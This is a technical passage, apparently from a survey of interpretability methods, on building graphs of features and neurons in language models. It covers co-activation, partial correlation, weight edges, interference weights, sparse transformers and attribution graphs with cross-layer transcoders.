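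Rare concepts are a problem for any graph of this kind. If two features each fire only once in the corpus, on the same token, their Jaccard similarity is 1. Between two of GPT-2's middle layers, 86% of feature pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 10 million tokens. A link between an obscure town and its country could therefore be based on a handful of sentences.

A later layer can't affect an earlier one at the same token, so the order of the layers limits which way an effect can run, but it doesn't show that there is one. Both features might respond to a third, or the later one might read the word itself from the residual stream. Balcells and colleagues tested for an effect by setting the earlier feature to zero, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, and measuring the change in the later one. The average effect grew with all four measures of similarity, but the relationship was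 weak, and weakest for Jaccard. As with any ablation, a backup feature may also have hidden some effects. The links are therefore a reasonable way to choose which pairs to test, but the tests are still needed.

### Removing indirect links

Co-activation graphs also contain many indirect links. Suppose the activations of a "France" feature and a "Paris" feature have a correlation of 0.8, those of "Paris" and "Eiffel Tower" have one of 0.5, and those of "France" and "Eiffel Tower" have one of 0.4. All three pairs look connected. But 0.8 × 0.5 is 0.4, so "Paris" accounts for the entire correlation between the other two. The partial correlation makes this exact. For features $x$ and $z$, given $y$, it is

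$$r_{xz\cdot y} = \frac{r_{xz} - r_{xy}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xy}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}},$$

which here is zero. Once someone knows how active "Paris" is, the activation of "France" doesn't help to predict that of "Eiffel Tower", at least with a linear formula. If the correlation between "France" and "Eiffel Tower" had been 0.6, the partial correlation would have been about 0.38, and the direct link would have stayed.

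A conditional-dependence graph applies this test to every pair, given all the other features at once. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* showed how to do this efficiently when there are many variables and few true links. The method, also called nodewise LASSO, predicts each feature's activation $f_j$ from all the others by choosing coefficients that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(f_j(t) - \sum_{k \ne j}\beta_{jk}\, f_k(t)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{k \ne j}|\beta_{jk}|.$$

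The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients become the neighbours of feature $j$. In the example, the regression for "Eiffel Tower" would keep "Paris" and drop "France".

*Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* applied this method to 131,000 features from layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B. Running the full regression for every feature would take a lot of compute, so the paper first used ordinary correlations to shortlist candidate neighbours. It then ran the regressions and kept a link only if each feature was selected in the other's regression. It repeated the process on 30 random samples of web text. For each sample, it also ran a control that shuffled every feature's activations separately to remove any real dependence between features.

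| Samples in which a link appeared (at least) | Links found | Links expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
| 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| 30 | 302 | 0 |

A graph from a single sample would have been almost entirely noise. Requiring a link to appear twice lowers the estimated share of false links to about 3.5%, but this estimate relies on only one shuffled control per sample.

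The 302 links found in every sample joined 227 features. Most of the smallest groups consisted of near-duplicate features. The clearest larger groups concerned grammar, with groups for possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", and "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb. Grammar features may be the most stable because every sample of text contains plenty of grammar. A link between a country and its capital might be just as real but absent from most samples.

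Conditioning can leave indirect links in the graph and remove real ones. The theory behind the method assumes that activations follow a bell curve, but most SAE activations are zero. If the short list omits the feature responsible for an indirect link, the link stays. Feature splitting can cause a real link to be lost. If it has produced two almost identical "Paris" features, the regression for "France" may keep one and drop the other, and may do the reverse on a different sample, so the link between Paris and France could fail the stability test.

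*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) also combined screening, nodewise LASSO and resampling, and compared FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, with WMDP-bio, a body of text about hazardous biology. The graphs were sparse and stable under resampling, and many features had neighbours with related meanings. Neither the similarity of decoder directions nor raw correlation explained the links well, so conditioning changed the graph substantially. Some of the structure appeared in both bodies of text and some in only one. Comparing the two bodies of text is more informative than resampling, because links that are stable across samples of web text may still be peculiar to web text.

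### Graphs of hidden units

Researchers have also built co-activation graphs without a learned dictionary. They have mostly used these graphs to predict how well a model performs, and have put less effort into labeling the nodes. In *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models*, Weil, Horta and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers, which assign texts to categories. They used a small transformer of their own and BERT, an older model from Google. Each node was a hidden unit, and each link was the correlation between two units' activations. The graphs revealed groups of related categories, and the more similar two categories were, the more often the model confused them.

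This suggests that the graph reflects something about how the model separates categories. But categories with similar vocabulary would activate similar units and also be easier to confuse, so the result doesn't show that the links provide any information beyond a simple comparison of average activations.

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, tried to predict how well a model would handle a given text. For each text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, they computed the correlation between every pair of units in a layer. They then trained a second network to take in the resulting graph and predict the model's perplexity on the text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

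On texts not used to train it, the second network's predictions correlated with the true perplexity at about 0.95 for Pythia 160M and Qwen 2.5 0.5B, and about 0.92 for GPT-2. For six larger models, with the weakest links removed, the predictions explained 71% to 92% of the variance. Keeping only the strongest 1% of links in the smaller models still gave correlations above 0.71. Simple summaries, such as the total strength of all links, had no clear relationship with perplexity.

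The graphs predict perplexity well, but this is little evidence that they capture knowledge, because the text determines both the graph and the perplexity. A repetitive list, for example, is easy to predict and also makes units' activations rise and fall together. The graphs became predictive after only eight steps of training, when a model has learned hardly any facts. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence that the structure emerges early, but it is also consistent with the graphs mainly recording properties of the text.

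The nodes that the paper calls neurons are coordinates of the model's hidden states, 768 per layer in Pythia 160M, not hidden units of an MLP layer. A rotation of the residual stream, which needn't affect the model's behaviour, could therefore change every link in the graph. In GPT-2, zeroing the most strongly connected coordinates did far more damage than zeroing weakly connected ones, raising perplexity by up to 263 times. This shows that the strongly connected coordinates matter to the model, but it doesn't give any of them a meaning that a reader could use as a label.

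### Graphs drawn for one unit

Some graphs in this literature describe a single unit and have words as nodes. Neuron to Graph, which Foote and colleagues introduced in 2023, graphs the patterns of tokens that activate one neuron. If a neuron fires on "York" only after "New", its graph has a path from "New" to "York". The path describes what the neuron responds to and involves no other neuron.

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, built similar graphs for 2,048 SAE features from GPT-2 Small. For each feature, they took the 30 tokens that appeared most often near its strong activations and linked any two that appeared near each other at least three times. They then compared the graphs' shapes using a method based on the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, which repeatedly updates each node's label using its neighbours' labels. The starting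 labels recorded how often a token co-occurred with others, not which token it was, so two features with entirely different words could have similar graphs.

The researchers sorted the features into ten groups and checked whether the features in each group responded to the same type of character, such as letters or punctuation. Grouping by token graph scored 0.760, about the same as grouping by decoder direction (0.754), while grouping by a plain count of each feature's tokens scored 0.854. Unlike grouping by decoder direction, grouping by token graph produced some groups dominated by letters. But the test used about 79,000 tokens of artificial text and measured only types of character, so it is no evidence that the shape of a token graph reveals a feature's meaning.

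### Patterns in the model and patterns in the text

A link between "capital" and "France" in one feature's token graph describes the text around that feature. Articles that mention two concepts can be enough to produce a link between their features, even though such a link looks more like a fact about the model. Winnicki and colleagues use co-occurrence in their textbook graph to show how concepts cluster across the text, and draw a separate graph for the model's mechanisms.

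The SAE itself can cause features to fire together. If its feature for "wine" has absorbed part of the direction for "France", that feature may fire with other features that use the "France" direction, regardless of what the model does. A commenter on *Broken Latents*, a post about co-occurring features, agrees with a proposal to look for such cases by comparing SAEs that use the same directions for encoding and decoding with SAEs that don't.

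Using a second body of text can remove links that depend on one source, but Paris and France appear together in almost any collection. A better test is whether the "France" unit still fires on sentences that mention Paris but not France, such as "She moved to Paris last year". If it does, the word "France" can't be the reason, and the association probably comes from the model. The exception is a mislabeled unit that responds to French places in general.

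## Links computed from weights alone

Computing a weight edge requires no text, so the edge can't come from a coincidence in the texts a researcher collected. However, so many units share the residual stream that what one unit writes often lines up slightly, by chance, with what an unrelated unit reads.

### From a writing direction to a reading direction

Suppose a transcoder feature $s$ in an early layer has activation $f_s$ and decoder direction $d_s$. It adds the vector $f_s d_s$ to the residual stream. A feature $t$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder direction $e_t$. Because the stream is a sum, this dot product is also a sum, with one term for each thing that earlier units wrote. The term from $s$ is

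$$f_s\,V_{st}, \qquad V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t.$$

$V_{st}$ is the weight edge from $s$ to $t$. If $V_{st}$ is 0.3 and the activation $f_s$ is 4, then $s$ adds 1.2 to the input of $t$. On another text, $f_s$ may change, but $V_{st}$ stays the same.

A cross-layer transcoder feature has a separate decoder direction for each layer it writes to. Its edge to $t$ therefore uses the sum of the directions for all the layers before $t$ reads the stream:

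$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{l=l_s}^{l_t-1} d_s^{(l_s \to l)}\Big) \cdot e_t.$$

Tokens can also be nodes. A token's embedding replaces $d_s$ when the token is the source, and its unembedding vector replaces $e_t$ when it is the target. Vocabulary projection, which lists the tokens a neuron promotes, therefore gives the weight edges from that neuron to the vocabulary.

Gated neurons need more than one edge per pair. If both neurons are split by sign, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do, the source writes along $\pm w_{\text{down}}$ and the target reads roughly along $w_{\text{gate}} \pm w_{\text{up}}$. Suppose the source's $w_{\text{down}}$ has a dot product of 0.2 with the target's $w_{\text{gate}}$ and 0.1 with its $w_{\text{up}}$. The four edges are then:

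| Source activation | Edge to the target's positive side | Edge to the target's negative side |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Negative | −0.3 | −0.1 |

These edges are good approximations only when the target is strongly active.

Features from an SAE on the residual stream need a different interpretation, because they describe what the stream contains and don't write to it. A strong edge between two such features in neighbouring layers may only mean that the same direction is still present. To show what happens between the layers, Winnicki and colleagues compute their links through a transcoder placed between two SAEs.

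### Overlap by chance

The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. The dot product of two random unit vectors in that space averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304} = 1/48$, or about 0.021. It exceeds four standard deviations, or 0.083, about three times in 100,000. If 65,536 source features could link to a target, about two of them would have a dot product with it above 0.083 by chance. With 65,536 targets, the graph would contain about 136,000 of these chance links.

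If the directions were random, raising the cutoff to 0.125 would leave only about four chance links among the 4.3 billion pairs. But unrelated features in a trained model can overlap much more than random directions do. A high cutoff would also delete any genuine links that are weak.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reinterprets the toy models from 2022 to explain why some overlap is unavoidable. In the pentagon example, five concepts share two dimensions. Suppose the network only has to pass each concept through unchanged. The ideal graph then has five links, each from a concept to itself, and the other 20 possible links are zero. That graph requires five mutually perpendicular directions, which cannot fit in a plane. In the pentagon, each concept therefore also has a link to each of the other four. These 20 extra links serve no purpose in the network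 and are called interference weights.

Olah and his co-authors offer two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between a weight's actual value and the value it would have if the model had room for every concept. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss, which measures how bad the model's predictions are. Both tests require too much computation to apply to every pair of features in a large model.

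Retraining can help separate genuine weights from interference weights. Olah and colleagues trained two toy models from different random starting points, each with 100 concepts in 20 dimensions. The genuine weights were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Size alone would nearly separate the two kinds in this simple setting, but they overlapped in size in a more realistic toy model with more complicated links between the concepts. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar overlap in a real language model, for a feature that fires on base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary.

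### Adding activity back in

Anthropic's interpretability team found signs of the same problem in an 18-layer language model. Even among the largest positive weight edges, those above the 99.9999th percentile, a substantial share joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. These edges can't have raised their targets' activations anywhere in that text, although they might matter on rarer text.

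In 2025, the team tried multiplying each weight edge by a measure of how often its two features are active together:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_s f_t]}{\mathbb{E}[f_t]}\;V_{st}.$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted toward tokens on which the target is strongly active. It modifies an earlier correction by Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), which averages the source's activation over all tokens but counts it as zero wherever the target is inactive.

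Suppose a "France" feature has a weight edge of 0.05 to a "Paris" feature and 0.10 to a "hockey" feature. Each target is active on 50 tokens at strength 2. "France" is active at strength 4 on 40 of the "Paris" tokens but on only one of the "hockey" tokens. The fraction for "Paris" is $(40 \times 4 \times 2)/(50 \times 2) = 3.2$, so its corrected edge is 0.16. The fraction for "hockey" is 0.08, so its corrected edge is 0.008. The "Paris" edge was half as strong as the "hockey" edge before the correction and is 20 times as strong after it.

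The team illustrated the improvement with examples. Many of the strongest raw edges of a feature that makes the model name a game led to features with no clear connection to games. After the correction, many more of the top edges made sense, and the sensible edges from the original list, such as one to a feature for ultimate frisbee, remained.

A corrected edge is not computed from weights alone, and the team found that some extremely small weights received high scores. Such links are mostly co-activation edges and have the same problems. The correction also misses inhibition. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the corrected edge is zero however strong the negative weight is.

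The team had more success by restricting the graph to one subject. They gave the model all 10,000 addition problems that pair two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept the 2,931 features active on at least ten of them. Most of the raw weight edges among these features made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into features for sums ending in 5. Addition is an unusually favourable case because a researcher can test a feature on every possible problem and describe it exactly, whereas nobody can list every possible input for a feature related to France.

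### Harmful links in a trained model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a model small enough to test thoroughly, with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They used a transcoder with 4,096 features for the MLP layer, then computed every direct weight between tokens, positions, features and logits, including those that pass through attention. This gave about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the model's parameter count.

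One of these weights is clearly interference. The model's last step in completing "ACETYLCHOLINE" is to add "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects a prediction in that text, it makes the prediction worse. The example doesn't depend on the quality of the transcoder, because the weight links one token directly to another.

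A large weight like this can survive training because it has little effect on the model's predictions. The researchers call the size of that effect the weight's effectiveness. For a weight $w$ into the logit of one token, it is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[f_s^2\,p(1-p)\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to that token. If other parts of the model have already made the token very unlikely, $p$ is close to zero and so is the effectiveness. With $f_s = 1$, a weight of 2 into a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.0002. A weight of 1 into a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, about 500 times as much. In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

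To test whether a weight improves predictions, which effectiveness doesn't show, the researchers also measured its helpfulness, meaning how much the loss rose when they removed it. Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, but moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones. A weight's raw size was only sometimes a good guide to whether a link made sense. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text pointed to pieces of Chinese characters, but those of a feature for the endings of French and other European words pointed to Arabic script.

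Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million links, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average, so a better way of detecting interference probably wouldn't make the graph small. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that a small graph would require a different set of nodes, one in which the same calculation needs fewer links.

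### Matching a feature to its later copies

Weights can also show when features in different layers represent the same concept. Laptev and colleagues (2025) match features across layers by comparing their decoder directions. Cosine similarity is the usual measure for this comparison. Balcells and colleagues used activations to follow the panic feature through six layers of GPT-2. Comparing decoder directions might trace it without running any text through the model.

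A match between decoder directions supports merging two nodes, but it doesn't show that one affects the other, because it compares two writing directions, while a weight edge uses one writing direction and one reading direction. The comparison can also miss a concept that continues across layers. If an MLP layer reads "Paris" along one direction and writes it along a perpendicular one, the decoder similarity is zero even though the model has kept the information. An edge through a transcoder feature could show this step if the transcoder has learned it.

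### What the product leaves out

The weight edges described so far link units at the same token. In "The capital of France is", information about France has to move to the last token, and attention does this. Each attention layer contains several heads, which move information between tokens independently. Head $h$ multiplies what it carries by a fixed matrix $M_h$. If the later token gives a share $A$ of that head's attention to the earlier one, feature $s$ at the earlier token adds

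$$A\,f_s\,(M_h d_s) \cdot e_t$$

to the input of $t$ at the later token, so the weight edge becomes $(M_h d_s) \cdot e_t$. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* uses SAEs and transcoders to make the paths through MLP layers and through what the heads carry exactly linear. But $A$ depends on the prompt, so weights alone can't show whether the head looks at "France" at all. The number of possible paths also grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, and information could pass through any of 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers.

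A feature's direct weights can be misleading if attention is left out. In Turner, Wu and Batson's model, one feature fired on new lines in lists of program declarations, but its largest positive direct weights came from positions in the text. These weights hardly mattered, because the same positions had an almost equal and opposite effect through attention. Attention also supplied the evidence that the text was code. The direct weights mattered mainly because strongly negative values for other kinds of white space stopped the feature from firing there. Someone who looked only at the largest direct weights would have mistaken the feature for a position detector.

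Most language models also rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. If $r$ is the size of the stream at that token, the contribution is closer to $f_s V_{st}/r$, so the same edge counts half as much when the rest of the stream doubles $r$. In many models $r$ grows from layer to layer, so raw edges into early and late layers aren't directly comparable. Turner and colleagues avoided the problem by training a model without rescaling.

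Links computed from weights alone also omit the nonlinear step at the target. Suppose two features each have an edge of weight 1 to a third, and each is either off or active at strength 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the third feature fires only when both are active, while with a threshold of 0.5, either one is enough. The edges are identical in both cases, so a graph without thresholds doesn't show whether the third feature acts as an AND gate or an OR gate.

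### Training models with few connections

Researchers can train a model to have few links instead of removing links from a finished model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

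The nodes in their graphs are neurons, individual channels of attention heads, and the points where layers read from or write to single coordinates of the residual stream. Each edge is a single nonzero weight. Single coordinates can be nodes here because each neuron reads only a few of them. Rotating the stream would mix the coordinates and make the zero weights nonzero, so the sparse weights give the stream special axes that an ordinary model's stream lacks.

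The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform the task with all other nodes fixed at their average values. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those from an ordinary dense model with the same overall loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer marks any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts. The main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think someone might be able to find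 this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

A circuit for counting brackets was harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. But the researchers could use the circuit to predict mistakes, which is better evidence than a plausible diagram because the predictions could have failed. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the model failed to close long nested lists correctly, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

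Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single edges have a describable function outside a chosen task. They removed one MLP weight at a time and collected the places where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "after an opening quotation mark". To test the rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, which had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance. Restoring it everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of the text. They then repeated the test on ten new samples of text:

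| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia 70M | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The sparse one had about six times as many describable weights as the other. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the stricter test. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Turner, Wu and Batson cite work by Drori, who replicated the sparse training and found that small, readable circuits can misrepresent what the model computes.

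The main drawback of sparse models is the computing power they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate is 100 to 1,000 times that of dense models of similar ability. When the total number of parameters was fixed, sparser weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. The three circuits they interpreted by hand concern quotation marks, brackets and the types of variables in code. None involves a fact about the world, and a circuit for such a fact might need many more links.

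They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on when to end a line of code with a colon had a weaker effect.

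## Links from attribution on a single prompt

An attribution edge is a weight edge multiplied by the source's activation on one prompt. It estimates how much that connection contributed on that prompt. Researchers score nodes similarly, by their contribution to the model's answer, and use the scores to decide which nodes to include in the graph.

### Scoring a unit's contribution

A researcher first chooses a number $m$ to explain, such as the logit of "Paris", or the amount by which it exceeds the logit of "Lyon". The simplest score for a unit with activation $v$ is its activation times the gradient:

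$$\text{score}_v = v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}.$$

If the activation is 4 and $m$ rises by 0.3 for each unit of activation, the score is 1.2. Setting the unit to zero would lower $m$ by exactly 1.2 if the slope stayed at 0.3 as the activation fell from 4 to 0.

The slope often changes, so integrated gradients, the method behind knowledge neurons, averages it over a path from zero to the normal activation. If the researcher has a contrasting prompt, the path can start from the unit's activation $v'$ on that prompt instead:

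$$\text{score}_v = (v-v')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v'+\alpha(v-v')}\,d\alpha.$$

Arora and colleagues approximate the integral with ten points on the path. Each point needs its own backward pass, which computes gradients from the output towards the input.

RelP needs only one backward pass. Arora and colleagues and another group, Jafari and colleagues, developed it at the same time. The method freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at the values they took on the prompt, then multiplies activation by gradient in the frozen model:

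- The rescaling before each layer becomes division by a constant.
- The share of attention that one token gives another becomes a constant.
- The Swish function of $z$ becomes $z$ times a constant, $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

A gated neuron's activation is then $s\,g\,u$, and both $g$ and $u$ depend on the input. In the earlier example with $g = 3$ and $u = 2$, $s$ is 0.95 and the activation is 5.7. Multiplying the input by the gradient gives 5.7 through $g$ and another 5.7 through $u$, which together are twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at this multiplication. The scores across the residual stream at any layer then add up to $m$.

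Scores can add up to the right total and still be wrong for single units, especially those that switch a neuron off. Suppose $g$ would be 3, but an earlier unit contributes −6 and brings it down to −3, while $u$ stays at 2. The neuron's activation is then about −0.3 instead of 5.7, so the earlier unit has lowered it by 6.0. But RelP freezes $s$ at 0.05 and gives the unit a contribution of only −0.3. Integrated gradients would recover the full drop of 6.0, because they follow the neuron's activation as the unit's contribution shrinks to zero.

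The same methods give scores for edges. For a source $s$ and a target $t$,

$$\text{edge}_{s\to t} = v_s\,\frac{\partial v_t}{\partial v_s}, \qquad \text{flow}_{s\to t} = \frac{\text{edge}_{s\to t}}{v_t}\,\text{score}_t.$$

If the target's activation is 5 and the edge is 2, the source supplied 40% of that activation. If the target's own score is 1.5, the flow is 40% of that, so 0.6 of $m$ passed along this link. The researcher also has to decide whether to count indirect routes. Blocking the gradient at the MLP layers between the two units gives only the direct effect, while leaving the gradient unblocked gives the total effect, including whatever passes through other neurons.

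### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a selection of nodes and edges that is meant to account for some behaviour. To test one, researchers set units to their average activations and measure how $m$ changes. Let $m(M)$ be its value in the full model $M$, $m(C)$ its value when only the circuit $C$ is left intact, $m(M \setminus C)$ its value when only the circuit is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ its value when every unit is ablated. Then

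$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose $m$ is 5 in the full model and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.2, its faithfulness is 0.8. If the model without the circuit gives 1.4, the completeness is 0.1.

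Both measures are necessary because models have backup mechanisms. If either of two groups of neurons can produce "Paris" without the other, a circuit containing just one group has a faithfulness near 1. Its completeness is also near 1, which shows that the graph omits a second route to the answer.

### Feature circuits and their error nodes

In 2025, Marks, Rager and colleagues published a way of building these graphs from SAE features, which they call sparse feature circuits. They score features with integrated gradients and keep the highest. Since an SAE never reproduces the activations exactly, the graph also needs a node for what it missed. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* writes the model's activation as

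$$x = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon,$$

where the remainder $\varepsilon$ becomes an error node when researchers include it in the circuit. Without error nodes, the features would have to account for an answer that depends partly on information they don't contain. With them, the graph can be accurate, but a reader learns nothing from the parts of it that pass through $\varepsilon$.

Readable feature circuits may also explain only a small part of a behaviour. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that in one study, the circuits researchers interpreted were smaller than those used for the main scores and had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

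### Attribution graphs over cross-layer transcoders

Following an SAE feature through an MLP layer requires dealing with the layer's neurons and their nonlinear functions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing every MLP layer with the features of a cross-layer transcoder. Its transcoders have up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

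The replacement is far from perfect. For the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This test was harder than it sounds, because the team had kept only prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, the team therefore makes a second, local replacement:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and rescaling factors.
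2. Freeze both at the recorded values.
3. Add an error node at each token and layer for the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP layer's.
4. Draw a node for every active feature, every token of the prompt, every error and the most likely output tokens.
5. Give each edge a weight equal to the source's activation times its total weight to the target, including paths through the frozen attention heads.

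Everything between two features is now linear, so the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. If the input to a "Paris" feature is 6, the edges might contribute 3.5 from "France", 1.5 from "capital" and 1 from an error node. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the contribution from the error node can't be traced any further back.

Roughly a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges still remain, so researchers inspect the features and group similar ones into "supernodes". Published diagrams show these hand-made groups.

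In one example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word lead to features for writing its first letter in the right position, and these support a group of features called "say DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention. Their method freezes attention patterns, so the graph shows what information attention moved but not why.

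The error nodes make the local replacement model's output match the original model's exactly on the prompt, but the two models may reach that output through different steps. To check the steps, the team increases or decreases feature activations in the original model and compares the effects with the graph's predictions. They report that the effects generally go in the predicted direction, with some deviations.

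### Steps that the transcoder skips

Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out a step that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they knew how it worked. The network takes four true-or-false inputs. Its first layer computes whether the first two inputs differ and whether the last two differ, and its second layer checks whether both pairs differ. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features had memorised the right outputs for each combination of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, kept the two steps separate.

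The sparsity penalty encourages this because it increases only a little when an active feature writes to more layers. The penalty usually depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 4. A transcoder could therefore link "Dallas" directly to "Austin" even if the model computes "Texas" as an intermediate step.

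The evidence from real language models is preliminary. In Gemma 2 2B, graphs from a cross-layer transcoder attributed almost all of the answer to features in the first two layers, while graphs from ordinary transcoders spread it evenly over the model. The graphs also differed when the model recited the MIT software licence. Where the next word is "sell", the ordinary transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the answer to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, so the features seem to be part of a general skill. The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent features, and its graph looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the model's true steps, so the ordinary transcoders might be the ones that are wrong.

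If the bias is mainly towards skipping steps, then the presence of an intermediate node in a cross-layer graph is better evidence about what the model uses than its absence. For example, a graph without "Texas" would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### Circuits of neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether graphs of plain neurons could be as small and accurate as graphs of features. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a subject-verb agreement benchmark from Marks and colleagues. The model receives the start of a sentence and has to assign a higher logit to the correct verb form, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Each sentence has a partner whose subject differs in number. The researchers scored units on 300 pairs for each of four sentence types, kept the highest-scoring units, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. Here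 $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the other form.

Earlier studies underrated neurons because the "neurons" they compared with features were the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which, unlike the hidden units, are not a privileged basis. Using the hidden units instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP eliminated this difference, and a circuit of about 200 neurons, counting a neuron once for each token where it matters, was almost perfectly faithful and complete. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons.

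The comparison probably isn't biased against SAEs, because the researchers allowed error terms into the SAE circuits. One error node can replace many features, which would make those circuits look smaller. The pattern also held in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and when the researchers scored units without the partner sentences. The choice of scoring method may matter less for larger components, though. On a separate benchmark, whose nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers, RelP and a method based on ordinary gradients both had an average error of 0.08.

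The links were much less sparse than the nodes. The researchers took the top 1,000 neurons, which gave up to 500,000 possible links per example, and removed the weakest links. Scoring links by direct effect with RelP worked better than using total effects or integrated gradients, but it took about 100,000 links to reach a faithfulness above 80%. The paper describes that as 10% of the candidates, although by its own maximum it would be at least 20%. A person can look through 200 neurons in an afternoon but can't read 100,000 links, so the paper's title, which calls neuron circuits sparse, is much truer of the nodes than of the whole graph.

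The benchmark is also about grammar, where a few neurons for singular and plural might be enough. Recalling a fact could involve more of the model.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

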